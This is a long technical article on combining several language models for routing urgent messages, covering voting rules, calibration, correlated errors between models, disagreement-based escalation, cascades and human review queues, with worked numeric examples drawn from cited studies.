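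A routing service can settle a tied vote by considering how harmful a missed case would be. If a panel of four flags every tie, two votes are enough to flag a case; otherwise it takes three. This choice can be easy to overlook in software. Liu and colleagues' formula requires yes votes from at least half of the classifiers. With three classifiers, that is the same as requiring a majority, but with four it would turn every tie into a yes. A service can also send tied cases to a person.

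When there are several categories, one can win the vote without a majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large panel of independent voters will find the right category even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right category than any particular wrong one. More categories can therefore help a panel. In Ai and colleagues' simulation, the plain vote's accuracy rose from 85.1% with two options to 92.6% with four, overtaking the best model, because the wrong votes were spread over three options. The gain would probably be smaller for urgency, where wrong votes tend to fall in neighbouring categories.

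When categories are ordered, a panel can sort its verdicts and take the middle one, the median. If three models choose "monitor at home", "see a doctor within 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now", the vote is tied, but the median is the doctor's appointment. A theorem by Morreau, described in the encyclopedia, shows that the median becomes more reliable as an independent panel grows if each voter's bias is smaller than its chance of being right. Bias here is the difference between a voter's chance of rating a case too high and its chance of rating it too low. Emergencies belong in the highest category, so a model can only err by rating them too low, and its bias equals its error rate. Each model must therefore recognise more than half of all emergencies, or a larger panel will miss more of them.

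### Can a vote share be read as a probability?

If seven of ten models flag a message, the chance that it is urgent is not necessarily 70%, because the vote share is not a probability of urgency. In the earlier example, when only B flags a message, the vote share is 50% but the chance of urgency is about 4%. A service that compared the vote share with that example's 5% risk cut-off would therefore flag a message that it should leave alone.

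The majority's vote share can also understate its chance of being right. Suppose three independent models are each right 80% of the time and the two possible answers are equally common. When the models split two to one, the majority has 67% of the votes but is right 80% of the time.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested how well such numbers match reality on 39 human-labelled datasets. Vote shares were usually too cautious, and Dawid–Skene probabilities were too confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene. Shared errors would explain the overconfidence, as with the two copies of model B.

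They also tested panels of language models, but report two inconsistent sets of gaps. One gives 1.5 points for vote shares and 8.9 for Dawid–Skene, and the other gives 9.2 and 17.1. Dawid–Skene is worse in both. The models were mostly small, and the tests covered only two datasets.

Adding voters does not make the vote share a better estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. If a very large panel has independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the right answer gets about 80% of the votes in every case. The majority is almost never wrong, so the vote share understates how likely it is to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as an independent panel grows, its vote shares become perfectly calibrated only if the average voter's accuracy approaches 100%.

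Labelled cases can help correct the probabilities. A common method, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This makes the probabilities either more extreme or less extreme without changing which answer wins. On the human datasets, it reduced the gap for Dawid–Skene from 13.6 to 5.9 points, but the gap for vote shares only from 12.0 to 10.6. Averaging the outputs of several voting methods before scaling reduced the vote-share gap to 8.5.

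A service with only two or three models can avoid these corrections by labeling a sample of cases from each combination of yes-or-no verdicts and recording what share were urgent. These shares account for errors that the models have in common. Two models produce four combinations and three produce eight, but ten produce 1,024, and most of those occur too rarely for this method to work.

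## How much does agreement between models prove?

When two models agree that a message is not urgent, a routing system can close the case without showing it to anyone. That is safe only if the models rarely make the same mistake. But language models' errors are often correlated, so they fail on the same cases more than independent models would.

### The effective number of votes

To measure the correlation between two models' errors, researchers mark each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the models' error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the correlation is

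*r* = (share of cases that both get wrong − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. If each model is wrong on 20% of cases and both are wrong on 10%, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* models with an average correlation of *r*, it is

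*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey research, where ten neighbours tend to provide less information than ten strangers. If each model is right with probability *p*, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes as *p*(1 − *p*)/*k* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *n* independent models, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

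Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such models already count as 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.391 = 2.56.

Repeated runs of one model also share errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Prompting each attempt to use a different reasoning strategy did not help.

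The effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out. Consider two panels of three models that each decide 100 yes-or-no cases. Every model is wrong on 20 cases and every pair shares 10 errors, so both panels are worth 1.71 votes:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
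| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Majority right | 90% | 70% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 60 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

Voting helps panel 1 and harms panel 2, but a unanimous verdict is more trustworthy in panel 2.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. If every model is wrong, no vote or router that picks one of their answers can be right. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate implied by correlations between pairs.

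### Nine judges and 100 human labels

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli's study of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among these people.

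The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. The difference is two pairs, fewer than the 11 tied votes that the software broke arbitrarily.

Kohli then simulated a panel whose models made errors independently. The simulation drew each model's vote at random, 10,000 times per pair, using the measured rates at which that model confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Each model had the same error rates in both panels, so the gap comes from the real models' tendency to make errors on the same pairs.

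All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on 63.1% of pairs.

Weighting the models' votes by their accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and combining their votes with the Dawid–Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the score to 69.2%.

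Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of pairs with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer to these 51 pairs. The 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts is therefore probably higher than it would be in an ordinary stream of cases, most of which are less contested.

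But ambiguity does not explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a test where each comparison between two chatbot replies has one fixed right answer, they were worth 1.99. The panel was right on 92.7% of those comparisons, while its best member alone was right on 95.5%.

### More accurate models share more errors

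Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared errors on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 exam questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choices would match 13% of the time, and 60% on HELM, where random choices would match 33%.

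More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, share a wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared models of similar ability from different developers and also found that their mistakes became more similar as ability increased.

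These findings describe older models, but Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 comparisons between chatbot answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, so their votes were equivalent to 2.77 independent votes.

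Mistakes in a test's answer key could account for part of this difference. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the models appear to share an error. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores 92% may have been right on up to a quarter of the questions it was marked wrong on. The same 2% would matter much less for a model that scores 66%.

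A test of legal knowledge shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

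The panel's weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%, do not by themselves explain the result. If 15 models with these accuracies had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that the models can collectively answer the questions, but no voting rule can recover the right answers without outside help. The 98.4% probably overstates their collective ability, because one of 15 models can easily pick the right option out of four by luck. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model was right on every question when the models chose from a list, but all failed on 10 questions when they had to write their own answers.

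Models may all get a question wrong without sharing a misconception. Of the five such questions in the Colombian test, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one involved a disputed legal doctrine.

### Why models share errors

Models may make the same mistakes because companies train them on much of the same internet text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce factual errors from that text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper suggests shared data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but does not separate their effects.

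Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models on about 200 examples of better and worse answers. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This shows only that a little of this training does not make small models' errors as similar as those of leading models.

Shared lineage has a measurable but often small effect. On the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same architecture shared wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Buying models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

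Models may also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimated the difficulty of each HELM question from the answers of 72 models. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the unexplained correlation between models, and some correlations became slightly negative. But this method treats a question as hard when many models get it wrong, so it cannot distinguish a difficult question from a misconception that all the models share. When the paper analysed OpenAI's models alone, it found almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained, but it found more between those same models after adding other companies' models to the analysis.

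A vote fails whenever every model gets the case wrong, but the remedy depends on why they do. Adding a model trained on different data may correct a misconception the others share, but it is less likely to help with a case that is hard for every model.

### When models A and B miss the same messages

In the message example, accepting a flag from either model catches 198 of the 200 urgent messages if the models' errors are independent. If B misses every urgent message A misses, the same rule catches 190, no more than A alone. Reviewers would also read about 176 extra false alarms a day, assuming the models' false alarms are still independent.

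In that case, the correlation between their misses is only 0.46, the highest possible for two models that miss 5% and 20% of urgent messages. At Kohli's average of 0.391, the models would share about 9 misses, and the either rule would catch 191 urgent messages. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore remove nearly all the benefit of a second model.

Agreement between models is less reassuring when they make the same errors. If the errors of models A and B are independent, about 1 in 4,300 of the messages that neither model flags is urgent. If B misses every urgent message that A misses, the figure is about 1 in 865. The number of messages that neither model flags rises only from 8,646 to 8,654, so the service would be unlikely to notice the difference from that count.

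### Checking the cases on which models agree

People can find the errors that models share only by checking a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Two recent audits found few errors in agreed labels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert checked 400 product labels that a majority of a panel of models had supported, and overturned 12 (3.0%). All 12 were among the 300 labels on which the panel was split. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), people checked 90 of 1,400 labels on which two rounds of review by language models had agreed. They changed 2, which implies an error rate of about 0.85% after adjusting for the sampling method.

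Both rates are far below the 9.1% for unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study, which deliberately included many contested cases. An organisation therefore has to measure the error rate on its own cases.

Agreed cases can still contain errors even when a sample of them has none. If reviewers check *n* random agreed cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The *SynthAVE* expert found no errors among 100 unanimous labels, so up to about 3% of such labels could still be wrong. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 agreed "not urgent" verdicts are wrong, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of those messages without finding an urgent one, which would take a month at 100 messages a day.

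In the CyberGym audit, two reviewers checked each case independently without seeing the models' labels, so they could not simply accept the models' answer. The message service could audit only the messages that neither model flagged, since reviewers already read the flagged ones.

Agreement can also help reviewers decide where to look first. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to find possible mistakes in the answer key of a test about images. When all three agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the researchers marked the question for human review. They did not correct the key automatically, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time.

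### Does choosing different models help?

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be more useful than a stronger one that repeats the panel's mistakes.

They also calculate how much error remains in a very large panel. Suppose that every model has accuracy *a* and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. The panel's error rate then approaches

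Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time and a *ρ* of 0.5, this limit is about 12%. With independent errors it would be zero. The *ρ* in this formula describes a hidden score behind each error and is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

Experiments suggest that diversity helps mainly when the models are about equally good. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models. Majority votes were less accurate than the trio's best member, by an average of 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones, because weak models could outvote a strong one. When Chen used different models of similar accuracy, three models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On a set of maths problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points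 and could have been due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to a panel had mixed effects. On the 400 comparisons of chatbot answers, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 comparisons of answers for safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the larger panel scored 71.3% and those three models scored 68.0%.

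Choosing models from different companies or with different designs does not reliably make a group of models diverse. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) recommends choosing models whose outputs differ rather than models that process text differently internally. But different outputs are not enough, because a model can differ from the others by making more mistakes.

For an emergency service, the most useful test of a second model is how many of the first model's misses it catches. The service could use random audits and past incidents to find urgent messages that A missed, then run B on them. If the models' errors are independent, B should catch about 80% of these messages, the same share it catches of all urgent messages. If it catches almost none, adding B would increase the reviewers' work without making callers much safer.

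## Should disagreement itself trigger escalation?

A service that runs two models on every case can treat a disagreement between them as a warning. The system acts on the verdict if the models agree and passes the case to a stronger model or a person if they don't. The simplest version only compares the two verdicts, so it doesn't need correct labels or confidence scores.

Models A and B disagree on about 1,183 of the 10,000 messages in the earlier example if their errors are independent. If a person already reads every flagged message, escalating these disagreements is the same as using the either rule.

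Escalating disagreements helps most when the service acts automatically on agreement. Suppose it alerts an on-call team without human review. If it relied on model A alone, it would miss 10 urgent messages and raise 980 false alarms a day, a total of 990 errors. If it acts only when A and B agree, and reviewers settle every dispute correctly, 22 errors remain. These are 2 urgent messages that neither model flags and 20 harmless ones that both flag. Reviewing 12% of the messages therefore prevents 968 errors a day. The reduction would be smaller if the models made more of the same errors.

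### Cascades that use agreement

A cascade is a chain of models in which a cheap one answers first and hands some cases to a costlier one. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, let agreement decide which cases move up:

1. Several small models answer the same case.
2. If a large enough share of them give the same answer, the system returns it.
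3. If not, the case goes to the next level, where larger models repeat the process.
4. At the last level, the system accepts whatever answer it gets.

Escalating on disagreement doesn't require training a router, but the system has to run several small models on every case. Suppose three small models each cost a fiftieth as much as the large one, and 30% of cases escalate to the large model. The average cost is 3/50 + 0.30 = 0.36 of the cost of always using the large model. If each small model instead costs a quarter as much, the average is 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05, so the cascade costs more than always using the large model. Kolawole and colleagues report prices 2 to 25 times lower than those of earlier language-model cascades.

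Labels are easy to compare, but two models rarely write the same paragraph, so Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) compare the meanings of answers in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*. Each small model writes a full answer, and software scores the similarity of each pair, for example by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system selects the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. If that answer's score is high enough, the system returns it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a large model, Llama 3.1 70B.

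The researchers compared this method with one that uses a small model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its words. Both cascades had 40% of the computation that the large model would need for every case:

| Task | Agreement | Own confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
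| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia questions without a source | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Each task has its own measure of quality, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Agreement did slightly better than confidence on three tasks and clearly worse on trivia. The table shows the best combination of small models for each task, so a user who has to choose one in advance may do worse.

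Similarity of meaning is a risky signal for routing, because two replies to a patient can match almost word for word and differ only in whether the patient should go to hospital tonight. A routing service would do better to compare the destinations that the replies imply.

### A second model's surprise

Agreement is usually a yes-or-no signal, but a second model can also provide a measure of how strongly it disagrees. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own, and they record the probability it assigns to each word. Lower probabilities indicate stronger disagreement.

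In their example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen 2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, which is a sign of an error. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−average of ln *p*),

where the average runs over the answer's words or word fragments and *p* is the second model's probability for each. If every *p* is 1/2, the score is 2. If every *p* is 1/100, it is 100.

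Escalating on disagreement is meant to catch confident errors. When a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, a warning based on its own uncertainty won't trigger. A second model may still assign that answer a low probability, unless it makes the same error.

Gorbett and Jana measured the quality of the warning by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. On MMLU exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, and it was better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first. On these questions, the accuracy gap between the models wasn't clearly related to the quality of the warning.

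The researchers also used the score to route questions to the second model, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovered, averaged over all escalation rates. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity recovered 80% of the gap, and the first model's own uncertainty recovered 55%. The paper puts random routing at 0%, but its formula implies 50%, so routing by the first model's uncertainty was hardly better than chance.

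Results on trivia questions were mixed. When Qwen 2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B on questions that came with a source text, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's perplexity on its own answer. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than today's leading models.

Methods that make the second model write its own answer gave better warnings, but used 10 to 100 times as much compute per question. Avoiding that extra compute matters when answers are long. If the answer is a one-word routing verdict, the second model can produce its own with about as much compute as it needs to read the first model's, as long as it doesn't reason at length beforehand. The perplexity of the first model's one-word verdict is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model assigns to it. Unlike a bare comparison of verdicts, this distinguishes a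 second model that slightly prefers another destination from one that is nearly certain of it.

### Would the stronger model do better?

All these signals estimate whether the first answer is wrong, but escalation helps only if the next handler gets the case right. Cases that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured the difference. They gave 250 school maths problems to a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and to the 12B version, which is about twelve times as large. Their accuracy figures imply these counts:

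| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The small model was wrong on 157 problems, but escalation would have corrected only 50 of them. A perfect detector of the small model's errors would therefore escalate 63% of all problems, although escalating only those 50, or 20%, would give the same accuracy. On another 22 problems, escalation would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

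The researchers tested a warning signal by having the small model answer each problem ten times and measuring how much its answers differed in meaning. This self-disagreement had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting that the small model was wrong, but only 0.734 for predicting that it was wrong and the large model was right. In a second sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648. Escalation corrects an error only when the large model is right, so a company that considers only the higher figure would overestimate how much escalation can achieve.

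The distinction also changes the escalation threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the earlier rule for an imperfect reviewer to a stronger model. The threshold is the stronger model's chance of being right, minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If escalating costs a tenth as much as an error, the large Gemma model's 48% accuracy on all the problems gives a threshold of 38%. But it was right on only 32% of the problems the small model got wrong, so the threshold should be closer to 22% for cases the small model will probably get wrong. Using the large model's average accuracy would send it many cases it cannot solve.

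Escalation by self-disagreement still worked on these problems. When the system escalated 56% of them, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. The system beat the large model because it kept the small model's answers to some of the problems that only the small model got right. These accuracies are low for school maths. The researchers cut answers off after 256 tokens (word fragments), which may have stopped the models before they finished some problems, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

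The gain in accuracy came at a price that a simpler cost calculation would have hidden. Ten answers from the small model cost 10 units, and 0.56 × 12 adds 6.7 units for the large model, for a total of 16.7. Always using the large model costs 12. In general, if the small model answers *k* times and the system escalates a share *r* of cases, routing saves money only when the large model costs more than

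*k* / (1 − *r*)

times as much as the small one. With five answers instead of ten, the total fell to 11.6 units at an accuracy of 52.0%.

Pishehvar and colleagues found other ways a test can mislead. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, self-disagreement seemed to predict errors very well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. But a simple count of the digits and operations in the question scored 0.84 and 0.83 without running any model, so self-disagreement reflected only the fact that long sums are hard. For routing, a similar check would be whether disagreement predicts errors any better than the length or topic of a message.

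Some tests also leave little room for routing to improve accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, always using the large model would have given 65.6% accuracy, and a perfect router would have reached 67.7%. Routing could therefore have added at most 2.1 percentage points, although it might still have saved money. In a small trial with trivia about obscure people and places, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Both lacked the facts, so a search tool would have helped more than a larger model.

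Some results also reversed from one dataset to another. The researchers used the large model's results on similar past questions to predict whether it would succeed. This method had an AUROC of 0.91 on the arithmetic problems but 0.52, no better than guessing, on the school maths problems. An organisation therefore has to test an escalation signal on its own cases with its own pair of models.

### Correcting for an unsure strong model

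Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, start from the same distinction. They prove that, with a limited number of escalations, the best policy ranks cases by the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak answer's chance of being right. Calculating this directly requires correct answers, so they estimate it from disagreement:

score = (how often the strong model disagrees with the weak answer) − (how often two runs of the strong model disagree with each other).

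Subtracting the second term removes disagreement that comes from the strong model's own uncertainty. Suppose the strong model contradicts the weak answer in 90% of its runs. If those runs all give the same alternative, two runs picked at random disagree 18% of the time, and the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the strong model's runs are instead spread evenly over ten answers, including the weak model's, two runs disagree 90% of the time, and the score is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The strong model contradicts the weak answer equally often in both cases, but it has a better answer to offer only in the first.

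The probability that each possible answer is correct is unknown, so the formula substitutes the share of runs in which the strong model gives that answer. The estimate is exact if those shares match the true probabilities, and poor if the strong model is confidently wrong. A strong model that makes the same mistake in every run never disagrees with itself. If the weak model is right, the score is then 1, its maximum, and escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

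Calculating the score directly would require running the strong model on every case, which escalation is meant to avoid. The researchers instead collect answers from both models on a set of training questions and train two small predictors, one for each term. In use, the system estimates the score from only the question and the weak model's answer.

They tested the method on maths problems, database queries and programming tasks, with a different pair of models for each. The table shows accuracy when the system escalated 20% of cases:

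| Cases chosen by | Maths | Database queries | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Weak model's own uncertainty | 46.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| Predicted error by the weak model | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Raw disagreement | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Corrected disagreement | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| Perfect knowledge of both models | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

Corrected disagreement uses no correct answers, but on all three tasks it beat the predictor of the weak model's errors, which learned from them. The correction helped mostly in maths, where it added 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 on the other two tasks.

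The benefit of the correction also depends on how good the strong model is. Noorani and colleagues had a weak model carry out multi-step tasks and escalate individual steps to a strong model. In a simulated online shop, where the strong model was very capable, corrected disagreement did clearly better than raw disagreement. In a test of calling software functions, where the strong model struggled, the two performed about equally.

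The correction matters less for a yes-or-no verdict. If the strong model contradicts the weak one in a share *p* of its runs, two of its runs disagree with each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the score simplifies to *p*(2*p* − 1). This is positive only when *p* is above one half, and from there it rises with *p*. Corrected and raw disagreement therefore rank the cases worth escalating in the same order. The correction only adds the requirement that the strong model would contradict the verdict more than half the time. With many possible destinations, the correction can also change the order.

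### Escalating on confidence instead

A system can also escalate whenever a single model's confidence is low, which avoids running a second model on the easy cases. The confidence threshold is hard to choose. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets it using labelled cases and provides a statistical guarantee.

Their models judge which of two texts people would prefer. To estimate a model's confidence, the researchers show it a few past choices by one human annotator and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with other annotators' choices. The confidence is the average probability the model gives to the winning text over these runs, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

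To find the threshold, the software starts with a very strict one, such as 0.999. It counts how often the model disagrees with people on the labelled cases where the model's confidence is above that threshold, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds the rate the user will accept. A case that falls below the first model's threshold goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

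In one test, the target was 85% agreement with people on comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. A cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, in line with the guaranteed 90%. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the divisions.

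The other 37% of cases would still need a person, or would get no verdict. Estimating confidence is also expensive. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every case. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and judged 61% of the cases.

The guarantee covers average agreement on the cases the system judges, so it is poorly suited to rare emergencies. In the message example, even a program that never flags anything would satisfy a 95% guarantee. A service would need a separate guarantee for urgent messages and enough labelled urgent messages to support it.

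The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A new kind of emergency could differ much more from past messages than one chatbot's answers differ from another's.

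The search for a threshold works well only if people agree more often with the model's more confident verdicts. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that this is sometimes not the case, even for GPT-4. Because the search stops at the first threshold that fails, one group of highly confident verdicts that people often disagree with can make the system escalate many cases it could have judged. They trained a small network to rank cases by how likely people are to agree with the model, and the resulting systems met their targets more often.

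Bachar and colleagues also trained a predictor, the second model described earlier, to estimate whether a moderation label is right. They compared it with escalation based on a single measure of the main model's uncertainty. For GPT-4o-mini on text posts, the best single measure escalated 331 cases at a reported cost of $132, while the trained predictor escalated 148 at $38. Trusting every label without any review cost $127, less than escalating on the best single measure.

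The $38 total counts the savings from caught errors twice, because the formula leaves out the cost of each error that reviewers catch and then subtracts it as well. The test contained 150 errors, and missing all of them would cost $127, or about 85 cents per error. At the researchers' ratio of 0.64, each review would cost about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the errors. The reviews and the 50 remaining errors would together cost roughly $122, only slightly less than the $127 cost of trusting every label.

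Escalation helps little when a review is almost two thirds as bad as an error. If an error were ten times as bad as a review, trusting every label would be as bad as 1,500 reviews, while using the predictor would be as bad as about 500 + 148 = 648. The predictor beats the single measure under either weighting, because it caught about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

On short videos in 12 languages, the results were less consistent. The predictor lowered the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini from $37 to $22, but was no better than the best single measure for two Qwen models and slightly worse for Llama 3.2 11B. Unlike disagreement between models, the predictor also requires labelled cases from the platform.

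### When reviewers run out of time

Every method so far assumes that someone is free to take the escalated case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats human review as a queue, which stays stable only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewers can finish them. If one reviewer handles 160 messages a day, the 1,183 disputes between models A and B need at least eight reviewers.

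Delays become serious before a queue reaches that limit. Suppose one reviewer finishes an average of 20 cases an hour, and arrivals and review times both vary at random. By the standard formula for such queues, a case takes an average of 1/(20 − *a*) hours from arrival to decision when *a* cases arrive per hour. That average rises from 15 minutes at 16 arrivals an hour to an hour at 19, so a model update that escalates slightly more cases could quadruple the time an urgent message waits for a decision.

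Longer queues may also make each review worse. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), every minute a reviewer spends on one case delays all the cases behind it. As the queue grows, the best response is to check each case less thoroughly, even if it looks just as risky. The benefit of escalating disputes depends on reviewers settling them correctly, so it would shrink as the number of disputes rises.

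One remedy is to escalate less when reviewers are busy. The paper on queues does this by raising the allowed error rate until reviewers can handle the number of escalations. That keeps the queue short, but the same message may then reach a person on a quiet day and get an automatic reply on a busy one. This seems dangerous for an emergency service, which may be busy because more people are in danger.

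The alternative is to keep the escalation rule and choose which cases people read first. Knowing only that the models disagree on a case helps little with that choice. If reviewers can read only 500 of the 1,183 disputes, a random selection contains about 19 of the 46 urgent messages. Starting with the disputes that only B flags, which are slightly more likely to be urgent, raises the number to about 20. By contrast, 152 of the 172 messages that both models flag are urgent. If these also need a person's review before anyone acts, reviewers should read them before any dispute.

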